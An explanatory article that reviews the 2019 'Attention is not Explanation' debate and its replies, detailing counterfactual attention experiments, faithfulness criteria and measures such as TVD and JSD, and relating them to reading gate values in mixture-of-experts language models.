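# The "Attention Is Not Explanation" Debate as a Precedent for Interpreting Gate Weights

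## What attention weights and gate values are, and what it means for them to explain

Attention and gating both control how much of each of several signals passes through a neural network. The network computes a number from its current input and multiplies a signal by it. An attention weight is the share, between 0 and 1, that one input position gets in a weighted average. A gate value multiplies the output of a component. In a mixture of experts (MoE), a design common in current large language models, that component is one of many parallel sub-networks called experts.

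These numbers are easy to print and plot, and researchers have long read them as explanations, taking a large number to mark an important word or expert. This reading of attention became openly disputed when Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, put very different attention weights into trained models and often got nearly the same predictions. Researchers now read the gate values of MoE models in much the same way, so the older dispute is worth revisiting.

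### Attention weights

The models in the 2019 dispute were mostly small text classifiers. A text of $T$ words enters an encoder, which turns it into $T$ vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$, the hidden states, one for each word position. The encoder was usually a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text once forwards and once backwards. The vector $h_t$ therefore carries information about word $t$ and also about the words around it, which makes it a contextualised representation. A scoring function $\phi$ compares each hidden state with a query vector $Q$ (in question answering, the encoded question) and returns one score per position. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

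$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(\phi(h_t, Q))}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} \exp(\phi(h_j, Q))}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for a three-word text become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model uses these weights to average the hidden states and predicts from the average:

$$h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the learned parameters of the output layer, and $\sigma$ converts the result into probabilities. Two common scoring functions are the additive form, $v^\top \tanh(W_1 h + W_2 Q)$, and the scaled dot product, $hQ/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the length of the vectors. Jain and Wallace tried both and got broadly comparable results, so the choice matters little.

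Today's language models are transformers, which repeat the attention operation in several "heads" in every layer. In the general form described by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) in *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the dispute, a query and a set of keys produce scores, a softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weights apply to a set of values. Jain and Wiegreffe (2023), one author from each side of the dispute, said in their joint talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters has roughly 160,000 separate attention patterns for a text of 100 tokens (40 layers, 40 heads, 100 positions). The 2019 classifiers had a single layer with a single head, so everything their output layer received about the text came through one weighted average. If attention weights explain predictions in any model, they ought to do so in these classifiers.

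### Gate values in a mixture of experts

A transformer layer normally contains one large feed-forward block that processes every token (a word or a piece of one). An MoE layer puts $N$ such blocks side by side and runs only a few of them on each token. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, set out the version that is now standard in open-weight models. The router is a single learned linear map. It takes the token's vector $x$ and returns a score for each expert, $s = W_r x + b_r$. The layer keeps the set $S$ of the $k$ highest-scoring experts, applies a softmax to their scores alone, and adds up their outputs:

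$$g_i(x) = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j \in S} \exp(s_j)} \ \text{ for } i \in S, \quad g_i(x) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}, \qquad y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

If four experts have scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0, and $k$ is 2, their gate values are about 0.73, 0.27, 0 and 0. The network doesn't run the third expert, even though its score is only 0.1 below the second's.

*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) used top-k gating of this kind, adding random noise to the scores and setting all but the top k to minus infinity before the softmax. The purpose was, and still is, to save computation. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models that Yoon and colleagues study, has 48 layers with 128 experts each and runs 8 experts per layer for each token. It therefore uses about 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters per token and produces 384 non-zero gate values. GPT-OSS-20B runs 4 of 32 experts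 per layer, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite runs 6 of 64, plus two shared experts that process every token.

The formulas $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$ and $\sum_i g_i(x) E_i(x)$ have the same form, but the first sums over positions in a text and the second over parts of the network.

The word "gate" also refers to an older mechanism in the LSTM, the recurrent network inside the encoders above. A sigmoid function maps a learned score to a value between 0 and 1, and the network multiplies one component of a signal by that value. A value near 0 blocks the component, and a value near 1 lets it through. Each gate works independently, so the values need not sum to a fixed total.

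### Why both kinds of number get read as importance

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) wrote in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Jain and Wallace quote this as a summary of the common view but leave out the rest of the sentence, which limits the claim with "at least for tasks with an alignment modeled between inputs and outputs", such as translation or summarisation. In translation, a weight ties an output word to a source word, and a bilingual reader can check whether one translates the other. Most of the 2019 datasets were for classification tasks, such as labelling a film review "negative", which have no such pairing to check.

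The unrestricted reading still appeared in the literature after the dispute. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) calls the weights "a direct indication" of which parts of the data matter most to the model, then immediately reports that researchers disagree about this.

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, define gate weights, each "indicating the contribution of expert j to the output". But a page later they note that an ordinary gate is trained purely for performance, so its values may not reflect interpretable properties of the experts. Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection*, build the gate values into the explanation itself. Their detector has six experts, each of which classifies a program from a graph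 of its control flow. A separate method scores how much each edge of the graph mattered to each expert. They then combine these scores into a single map, weighting each expert's scores by its gate value, because they take that value to show how strongly the expert contributes to the prediction. If that premise is wrong, the map will be wrong too, even if the scores for the individual experts are good.

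Attention weights are appealing as explanations because the model has already computed them and because they add up to 1, so they can be read as shares of credit. Bibal and colleagues point out that they also link the input to the rest of the network, and that training adjusts them for the task. Looking back, Jain and Wiegreffe add that the results are "cognitively satisfying", which is as much a reason for caution as a recommendation.

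The reading is arithmetically right in that $\alpha_t$ multiplies $h_t$ and $g_i$ multiplies expert $i$'s output. But the weight alone doesn't show that "this word produced the prediction", because the size of the multiplied signal also matters. A weight of 0.9 on a signal of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a signal of 3 contributes 0.3. For the claim to hold, the vector at a position must also represent the word there, which is doubtful once an encoder has mixed in the neighbours. The prediction must also depend on the weighting, so that a different weighting would have led to a different result.

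Recent papers on language models still measure attention, and some explicitly acknowledge this gap. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why models produce a word after an instruction not to. In the group of cases with most of the failures, the share of attention on the forbidden word inside the instruction averaged 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it complied. The share on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The paper warns that attention weights do not directly indicate information use.

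### Faithful and plausible explanations

Two people can agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether attention explains anything, because they want different things from an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and it is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Neither guarantees the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce persuasive reasons for a model's decisions, even though nothing in that training ties the reasons to what the model computed.

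Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge is likely to trust it without good reason. They also argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation.

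Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model only when content words are highlighted, and they would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

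Attention does fairly well on plausibility, though not everywhere. In a test by Vashishth and colleagues, cited in the survey by Bibal and colleagues, people judged whether the three most heavily weighted words in each of 200 examples were relevant to the prediction, and the judges agreed closely with one another (a Cohen's kappa above 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement). Another study in the survey, by Mohankumar and colleagues, found that on several datasets much of the attention went to punctuation, which is hard to accept as a reason for a prediction. Gate values start from a weaker position, because readers understand a word like "dreadful" at once, while "expert 57" means nothing to them until someone has worked out what that expert does.

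Faithfulness is harder to test, because nobody has a record of the model's true reasoning to compare with. Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests lean on three assumptions, often unstated:

- The model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- The prediction assumption: a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations that differ for near-identical cases then count against the method.
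- The linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. This licenses erasure tests, in which researchers delete the supposedly important words and expect the decision to change.

None of these assumptions is safe. Two computer programs can sort every list correctly by quite different procedures, so the model assumption is false if read literally, and Jacovi and Goldberg decline to endorse the linearity assumption. An experiment that finds different weights that leave the prediction unchanged is therefore evidence against attention as an explanation only if one accepts such an assumption.

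Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. An explanation simplifies and so loses information, which means a search for an input where it departs from what the model did will always succeed. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. Bibal and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, in which the most faithful explanation would be the black-box model itself if it didn't matter whether users could follow it. The same outlook leads Jacovi and Goldberg to warn that calling a design "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same testing as any other explanation method. They had attention in mind, but the warning applies equally to an MoE model with "interpretable" routing.

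### Three measures

The experiments need to quantify "nearly the same prediction" and "very different weights". Jain and Wallace used total variation distance for predictions and Jensen-Shannon divergence for weights. The best-known reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), uses the same two measures, so the results of the two papers are on the same scales.

Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities:

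$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i} |\hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i}|$$

If a classifier's prediction changes from 90% positive and 10% negative to 70% positive and 30% negative, the TVD is 0.2. Identical predictions give 0, and the maximum is 1.

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares two sets of weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ by measuring how far each lies from their average $\bar{\alpha}$:

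$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}[\alpha_1 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}] + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}[\alpha_2 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}], \qquad \mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

For a two-word text, weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) have a JSD of about 0.19. Moving all the weight from one word to the other, from (1, 0) to (0, 1), gives the maximum of $\ln 2$, or about 0.693, which is the same for a text of any length. A high JSD with a low TVD is a problem for reading the weights as the explanation. Routers can reach the maximum JSD more easily, because two selections with no expert in common have a JSD of 0.693 whatever their gate values are.

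Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings of the same items agree. It is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If attention ranks three words A, B, C and another measure of importance ranks them A, C, B, the rankings agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. Perfect agreement gives 1, no relation gives 0, and a full reversal gives −1. Researchers use tau to compare attention with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changes when they delete the word.

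Tau ignores how large the weights are, a weakness that both Jain and Wallace and their critics acknowledge. The film reviews in the 2019 experiments average 179 words, which gives 15,931 pairs of words. If five words hold almost all the attention, about 94% of those pairs consist of two words that get almost none, and a low tau may reflect little more than the random order of those words.

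## Jain and Wallace's counterfactual attention experiments

Jain and Wallace were worried about heatmaps, pictures of a text in which darker shading marks the words with larger attention weights. Papers often printed them to show why a model had made a prediction, and one of the two authors had himself presented attention as a source of interpretability. As far as they knew, nobody had tested the assumption behind the pictures, which is that heavily weighted words are responsible for the output. If it is true, they argued, two things should follow:

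- Attention weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters.
- Counterfactual weights, put in place of the ones the model computed, should change the prediction. If they don't, the replacements explain the prediction as well as the originals do.

Neither held consistently, though the size of the failure depended heavily on the encoder and the task.

### Tasks and encoders

Jain and Wallace trained models on ten datasets. Seven are for binary classification. In two of these, the model labels film reviews as positive or negative, using single sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and full reviews from IMDb. In the other five, it sorts 20 Newsgroups posts into baseball or hockey, sorts AG News stories into world or business, identifies tweets that report an adverse drug reaction, detects diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, and tells chronic from acute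 anaemia in another set of summaries. Two datasets test question answering. In the CNN set, the model fills in a name missing from a sentence about a news article, and in bAbI it answers questions about short artificial stories that need one, two or three supporting facts. In SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Average text length ranges from 8 words for the one-fact bAbI stories to 2,188 for the anaemia summaries.

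Most of the results come from a BiLSTM encoder, but Jain and Wallace also trained models with a much simpler averaging encoder for comparison. It computes $h_t$ by passing each word's learned vector through one linear layer and setting negative values to zero. This $h_t$ contains no information about neighbouring words, whereas the BiLSTM's vectors mix each word with its context. The attention layer computes weights and averages the vectors in the same way in both models. The averaging model did about as well as the BiLSTM on classification and markedly worse on question answering.

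### Agreement with other measures of importance

One of the two comparison measures was the gradient, which is how fast the output changes with a tiny change to the input at word $t$. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed while computing it. They argued that this suits a heatmap because it measures how much a word matters given the attention shown for it. The other measure was leave-one-out, the total variation distance between the model's predictions on the full text and on the text with word $t$ deleted. For each test text, they computed Kendall's tau between the attention weights and each measure, then averaged over texts.

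The table gives mean tau for some of the datasets, taken from the conference proceedings version. When a cell has several numbers, each is for a different class.

| Dataset | Average words | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 19 | 0.34, 0.36 | 0.61, 0.60 | 0.27, 0.32 |
| IMDb | 179 | 0.44, 0.43 | 0.67, 0.68 | 0.34, 0.34 |
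| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.07, 0.21 | 0.79, 0.75 | 0.06, 0.20 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.42, 0.40 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.41, 0.45 |
| CNN | 761 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| bAbI, two facts | 67 | −0.02 | 0.68 | −0.01 |
| SNLI | 14 | 0.31, 0.33, 0.31 | 0.59, 0.58, 0.57 | 0.16, 0.36, 0.34 |

A tau of 0.44 means that attention and the gradient rank about 72% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. For baseball posts in 20 Newsgroups, the figure is about 54% with the BiLSTM and about 90% with the averaging encoder.

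Statistical significance is a poor guide to the strength of the correlation here. The correlation is significant for every Diabetes summary but for only about half of the Stanford sentences, even though the taus are fairly close. The summaries are about a hundred times longer, and with that many words even a weak correlation is statistically significant.

Jain and Wallace put the gap between encoders down to contextualised representations. A short derivation shows why context should matter so much. In a classifier with one output, the score before the final $\sigma$ is a weighted sum of numbers, one per position:

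$$z = \theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t, \qquad v_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

Here $v_t$ is the score the model would give if all the attention were on position $t$. If word $t$ changes slightly while the attention weights stay fixed, only $v_t$ moves with the averaging encoder, so the score changes by $\alpha_t$ times the change in $v_t$. With a BiLSTM, word $t$ also influences the hidden states around it, so the score changes by $\sum_s \alpha_s \, \Delta v_s$, a sum over every position $s$ that the word reaches. A word that gets almost no attention itself can therefore have a large gradient because it affects a heavily weighted neighbour.

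The derivation also makes the averaging model's results somewhat less impressive. Its gradient contains the attention weight as a factor, so much of the agreement is arithmetic and would appear even if the weights favored uninformative words. The comparison is still a useful control for text length, since long texts can lower tau. IMDb reviews are equally long for both encoders, and the averaging model gets 0.67, so length alone doesn't explain the BiLSTM's 0.44.

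The exact figures call for some caution because they differ between versions of the paper. In another version, Jain and Wallace give BiLSTM gradient taus of 0.36 and 0.34 for IMDb and 0.18 and 0.11 for 20 Newsgroups. For the two-fact bAbI task, the tau is 0.25 in that version and −0.02 in the proceedings. Accuracy on the task also differs (0.48 against 0.65), so the two tables evidently describe different trained models. On all three datasets, the gap between the BiLSTM and the averaging encoder is larger than these differences between versions.

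Low agreement might reflect flaws in the other measures rather than in attention. Jain and Wallace therefore checked how well gradients and leave-one-out scores agree with each other. On the BiLSTM models, these two measures agreed with each other more than either did with attention. Their tau was on average about 0.25 higher than the tau between attention and gradients, and 0.2 higher than the tau between attention and leave-one-out scores.

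That check fails on a transformer. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared attention with five newer importance measures on DistilBERT, a small transformer. It used a method called attention rollout to combine the weights of all layers into one number per word. The mean taus between attention and the five measures ranged from 0.05 to 0.27. But the established measures agreed no better with each other. The tau between LIME and DeepLIFT, both widely used, was 0.07 on IMDb and 0.003 on Quora question pairs. Agreement was higher between closely related measures, such as Integrated Gradients and a measure built on it (0.39 to 0.55). Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop judging attention by rank correlation.

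*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that there is no particular reason to expect two methods that compute different quantities to agree, so their disagreement is informative only when both are meant to measure the same thing. Attention weights and gradients are different quantities by construction, which gives a reason to expect low taus between them. This objection applies less to the difference between encoders, because that difference compares the same two quantities in two models.

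### Shuffling the weights

The second requirement needs an experiment in which the weights change and nothing else does. Jain and Wallace's simpler version works as follows:

1. Run the encoder on a text, compute the attention weights, and record the prediction.
2. Shuffle the weights at random among the positions. If "waste" had a weight of 0.6, some other word now has it.
3. Recompute the weighted average and the prediction, leaving all the hidden states as they were.
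4. Measure the total variation distance between the new prediction and the original.
5. Repeat this for 100 shuffles and take the median distance.

They then plotted this median against the largest weight in the text. This matters because shuffling nearly equal weights changes almost nothing in any model. The heatmap can be tested only on texts where one or two words hold most of the attention, because shuffling those weights almost always moves the emphasis to other words.

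For many texts, shuffling the attention weights barely changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace's main example is an IMDb review whose author considers walking out after 15 minutes and ends by calling the film a waste of time. The BiLSTM gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the attention heatmap highlights "waste". Over 100 shuffles, the median change in the prediction was 0.006.

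That number makes the change look smaller than it is, because probabilities near 0 or 1 are compressed. A prediction of 0.01 corresponds to a score $z$ of about −4.6, and raising it to 0.016 takes an increase of about 0.5 in the score. The same increase would raise a prediction of 0.5 by 0.12, about twenty times as much. The predicted label is the same either way, so shuffling doesn't affect the decision. But a small change in a confident prediction doesn't show that the network's internal score stayed the same.

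Diabetes was the clearest exception. Shuffling caused large changes in the prediction for summaries that the model labelled positive, as the ordinary reading of attention implies. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words, such as "diabetic", almost determine the label by themselves, so the prediction drops when the weight moves elsewhere. Negative summaries have no such word. The same goes, to a lesser extent, for question answering, where the answer is a piece of the text and the model mostly has to find it. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that predictions on the CNN questions are hard to shift by shuffling, unlike sentiment predictions. Jain and Wallace call the Diabetes behaviour "the exception rather than the rule", and add that explanations are most needed for tasks like sentiment, where the label depends on the words in a more complicated way.

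In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) examined the hidden states to explain why shuffling the attention weights does so little elsewhere. If all the vectors in an average are nearly the same, the weights hardly matter. They measured this similarity with conicity, the average cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean of all the hidden states in the text, which is 1 when every vector points the same way. In a one-directional LSTM trained on much the same datasets, conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77. On IMDb it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors with random directions.

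They then trained the LSTM with a penalty on conicity. On IMDb, conicity fell to 0.08 and accuracy fell from 89.5% to 88.5%. Across their tasks, the penalised models became sensitive to shuffling. This is good evidence that the encoder, rather than attention itself, caused much of the insensitivity.

Similarity between hidden states can't be the whole cause. The ordinary LSTM's conicity was 0.61 on Diabetes, higher than on the Yelp and Amazon reviews, yet Diabetes is where Jain and Wallace found that shuffling mattered for positive cases. The comparison is rough because their encoder was a BiLSTM, but both results can be true, since conicity depends on every dimension of the hidden states while the output layer uses only the direction $\theta$. The state at "diabetic" can resemble its neighbours in most respects and still have a much higher $v_t$.

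### Searching for the most different weights

A shuffle moves weights blindly. Jain and Wallace's other counterfactual test looks for adversarial attention, the weights that differ most from the original while leaving the prediction nearly unchanged. For a text $x$ with original weights $\alpha$, it searches for $k$ alternatives at once:

$$\max_{\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(k)}} \ \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha] + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)}]$$

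$$\text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}[\hat{y}(x, \alpha^{(i)}),\, \hat{y}(x, \alpha)] \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i$$

The first sum pushes each alternative away from the original weights, and the second pushes the alternatives away from one another so that the search doesn't return $k$ copies of one answer. The limit $\epsilon$ is 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where small shifts across many possible answers can add up to a larger distance. In practice, Jain and Wallace replaced the hard limit with a heavy penalty for exceeding it and ran a standard gradient-based optimiser, again keeping the hidden states fixed. For each text, they recorded the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence among the alternatives that stayed within the limit.

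For a large share of texts, this came close to the maximum of 0.69, so the original and alternative weights fell on almost entirely different words. In the film review, the search moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. The paper's appendix shows eight more examples, each from a different dataset, in which the prediction changed by 0.001 to 0.006.

Very concentrated attention was only slightly harder to replace. In every dataset, the search still found very different weights for some texts in which one word dominated the attention. Positive Diabetes summaries again stood out because their alternatives stayed close to the original weights, while those for negative summaries could be very different.

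### Why alternatives are so easy to find

A toy example shows what the search is exploiting. Take a text of three tokens with $v = (2, 0, 1)$, so that full attention on the first token would give a score of 2, on the second 0 and on the third 1. Suppose the model computes the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0). The score is

$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 0 + 0 \times 1 = 1$$

The weights (0, 0, 1) also give a score of 1. The two sets of weights have no token in common, so their divergence is the maximum, $\ln 2$, yet the prediction is the same. Any weights of the form $(a, a, 1-2a)$ give a score of 1, with $a$ ranging from 0 to 0.5 between these two sets. Equal weights of one third each are one example.

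Shuffling the weights in the same example usually changes the output. Of the six ways to rearrange (0.5, 0.5, 0), two leave the score at 1, two raise it to 1.5 and two lower it to 0.5. The weights therefore matter to this model, even though a search finds a perfect alternative. Shuffling tests what usually happens when the weights change, while the search only has to find one exception, which is much easier.

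Finding different attention weights that give the same prediction becomes even easier as texts get longer. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens and therefore 179 weights, of which 178 can vary freely because they must all add up to 1. The model's output is a single number, and holding it constant removes one more degree of freedom. The weights can therefore vary in 177 dimensions without changing the prediction, and the tolerance of 0.01 gives them extra room. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) calls the set of possible weights effectively infinite and finds it unsurprising that several of them lead to the same prediction.

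Most of this freedom comes from the output layer. A BiLSTM with 128 units in each direction produces vectors of 256 numbers, and a weighted average of 179 such vectors can be enough to recover the weights uniquely, provided the vectors are different enough. The output layer then discards that information by reducing the 256 numbers to one. For a discharge summary of 2,000 words, even the average doesn't determine the weights uniquely. Question answering has more than one output, so keeping all the outputs fixed removes more dimensions of freedom, which may be part of why the CNN predictions are harder to shift.

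Attention weights can't be negative, so they have less freedom than a count of dimensions suggests. The score always lies between the smallest and the largest $v_t$. Matching it with entirely different words requires either words outside the original selection with values on both sides of the score, or one whose value equals it. If the score is −4.6, two such words with values of −6 and −3 match it with weights of about 0.53 and 0.47. The film review is easier to match, because every score below about −3.9 gives a probability within 0.01 of the original. A single word, even "was", is enough if its BiLSTM hidden state has absorbed enough negative sentiment from the rest of the review.

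The toy example also explains the Diabetes exception. Suppose the model had put all its weight on the first token and produced a score of 2. No other weights give exactly 2, because no other token has a value that high. If the score may drop by at most 0.01, the first token must keep a weight of at least 0.99, so the largest possible divergence is tiny. In a positive summary, "diabetic" seems to act like that first token. A negative summary has hundreds of words that point mildly to "no diabetes", and the model can average almost any of them.

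The geometry makes the search likely to succeed on a long review, so its success there is weak evidence about attention. Its failures are more informative, because they show that the prediction depended on particular words receiving the weight. The shuffles support Jain and Wallace's argument more strongly than the search does, since the number of dimensions doesn't guarantee that a random rearrangement will leave the output unchanged.

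Even a perfect alternative doesn't show that the original weights were misleading. With weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), the entire score comes from the first token, and with (0, 0, 1) it comes from the third. The computations differ, and in each case multiplying the weights by the values correctly shows where the score came from. The alternative shows only that the model could have reached the same output another way.

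Jain and Wallace seem to have noticed this difficulty. In one version of the paper, they say that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction. In the proceedings version, they drop that sentence and call the heatmap misleading only insofar as other weights would have given an equivalent result. They still claim that the weights are not unique, so nobody can conclude from a heatmap that the model made its prediction *because* the weights fell where they did.

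### What Jain and Wallace concede

Jain and Wallace limit their main findings to recurrent encoders in the proceedings version, and they list several other limitations. They don't treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as the truth about which words matter, and they admit that how strong a correlation "should" be is subjective. They still think attention's poor agreement with several measures should make users cautious. They tested only a few kinds of attention and left out tasks with text output, such as translation, on the grounds that people ask for explanations of classifiers more often.

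Jain and Wallace also allow that a prediction may have several good explanations. In the bAbI example in the appendix, John travels to the garden, Sandra travels to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. The answer word occurs twice, so attention to either "garden" could produce it. Jain and Wallace would want the model to highlight every adequate explanation, but they accept that someone else might be satisfied with one sufficient explanation.

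Jain and Wallace's most important concession is that the adversarial weights may be unlikely under the model's own attention module. The module computes each weight from the hidden states, using the same parameters for every text. The adversarial search ignores those parameters and picks weights separately for each of the 4,356 IMDb test reviews. For the module itself to emphasize "was", it would have to give a high score to the hidden state at that word, and changing its parameters to do so would also alter the weights in every other review. Jain and Wallace never looked for parameters that could do this, and a central part of Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply was that the weights were detached from the model.

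## Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply and the exchange that followed

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter, both then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, first published their objections to Jain and Wallace's paper in a 2019 Medium post, and Jain answered with a post of his own. Jain and Wallace then revised the paper and thanked both critics for their comments. *Attention is not not Explanation* responds to the revised version. Wiegreffe had a personal interest in the question because she had co-written a 2018 paper on a model that assigns diagnosis codes to clinical notes and uses attention to identify the supporting text. Jain and Wallace list that paper among their examples of work that treats attention as interpretable.

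Wiegreffe and Pinter dispute the original paper's counterfactual weights. They do not challenge the other half of the paper, the correlation experiments, which they call "convincing," although their blog post had questioned whether rank correlation was the right measure. Neely and colleagues later argued against such tests.

### Two objections to swapping the weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter call their first objection "Attention Distribution is not a Primitive". Jain and Wallace had treated each weight as an independent number that an experimenter can replace, but training adjusts the attention module's parameters together with those of the encoder and the output layer. People thought the weights might explain a prediction because the model had learned to attend to the heavily weighted words, and replacing the weights by hand removes that reason. Jain and Wallace also searched for adversarial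 weights separately for each text, so they did not show that a single model with one set of parameters would produce them.

This objection is stronger against the search than against the shuffles. The output layer does the same calculation wherever the attention weights come from, so if a shuffle leaves the prediction unchanged, the trained model's output layer was insensitive to those weights on that text. But hand-made weights can't show that the model had a second explanation available. Ju and colleagues, cited in the survey by Bibal and colleagues, go further, saying that a model with manipulated weights "cannot even be regarded as a trained model", which in their view makes the manipulation meaningless.

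Wiegreffe and Pinter's second objection is "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity". They argue that attention was only ever meant to provide *an* explanation, not *the* explanation. A model may be able to reach the same prediction through many different averages, but its attention module still produces one of them, and the existence of the others doesn't make that one false. They add that in Jain and Wallace's question-answering examples, the search only moved the attention to another occurrence of the right word, which is hardly a different explanation.

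Wiegreffe and Pinter say that how far this argument applies depends on what one wants from an explanation. If an explanation only has to be plausible, several can coexist, and only tests with people can judge them, which Jain and Wallace did not run. But Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for the output, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that exclusivity is a reasonable requirement for that purpose. They agree that if a model can produce very different attention weights for the same prediction, analysing its attention does not reveal how it gets from input to output. The two papers are therefore closer than their titles suggest, since Wiegreffe and Pinter accept Jain and Wallace's question but reject their experiment.

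*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still repeats the slogan to defend the attention scores that its model gives to the sentences of a legal case. It then removes the highest-scoring sentences and checks whether the prediction changes. This test is needed because the slogan only answers an objection and provides no evidence that a given set of weights explains anything.

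In a talk on their paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter set out three requirements for attention to count as a faithful explanation: it should be necessary for the model to perform well, it should be hard to manipulate, and the weights should still be useful outside the context in which the model learned them. The paper's four tests of these requirements use six of Jain and Wallace's binary classification datasets and the same kind of BiLSTM. Scores are F1 on the positive class. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that the model finds, and its maximum is 1.

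### Does the model need attention?

For the first test, Wiegreffe and Pinter froze the model's attention so that every word in a text of $T$ words gets a weight of $1/T$. If learned attention matters for the task, this variant should do clearly worse.

Replacing the learned attention weights with equal ones lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 on Anaemia, and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb. The loss was smaller on AG News (0.964 to 0.960) and 20 Newsgroups (0.942 to 0.934). Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded both news datasets from the later tests, reasoning that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Shuffling the weights should be expected to do little on a task where equal weights work almost as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter kept the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as a borderline case, but its loss (0.831 to 0.822) was practically the same as that of 20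 Newsgroups, so keeping one and excluding the other was somewhat arbitrary.

The uniform variant in this test is a separate model, so its success shows only that a network can do the task without learned weights. The network that has learned weights may still rely on them. A large drop in performance with uniform weights shows that attention helps the model, but not that the most heavily weighted words caused a particular prediction.

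### How much does attention vary anyway?

Training starts from random numbers, so changing the random seed gives a slightly different network even with the same data and design. Jain and Wallace had reported large divergences between original and adversarial weights, but not how much two ordinary training runs would differ. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained eight models from different seeds and compared their attention with the base model's, using the same plots as Jain and Wallace.

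Attention hardly changed from seed to seed on SST, but on Diabetes it changed a great deal for the negative summaries, those without the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace's search had found very different weights for these same summaries. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that this finding is less impressive given that changing the seed can also produce very different weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter use variation across random seeds as a baseline for judging adversarial models, but that variation is also a kind of instability. If retraining changes the highlights on a negative summary but not its label, a doctor shouldn't take much from those highlights.

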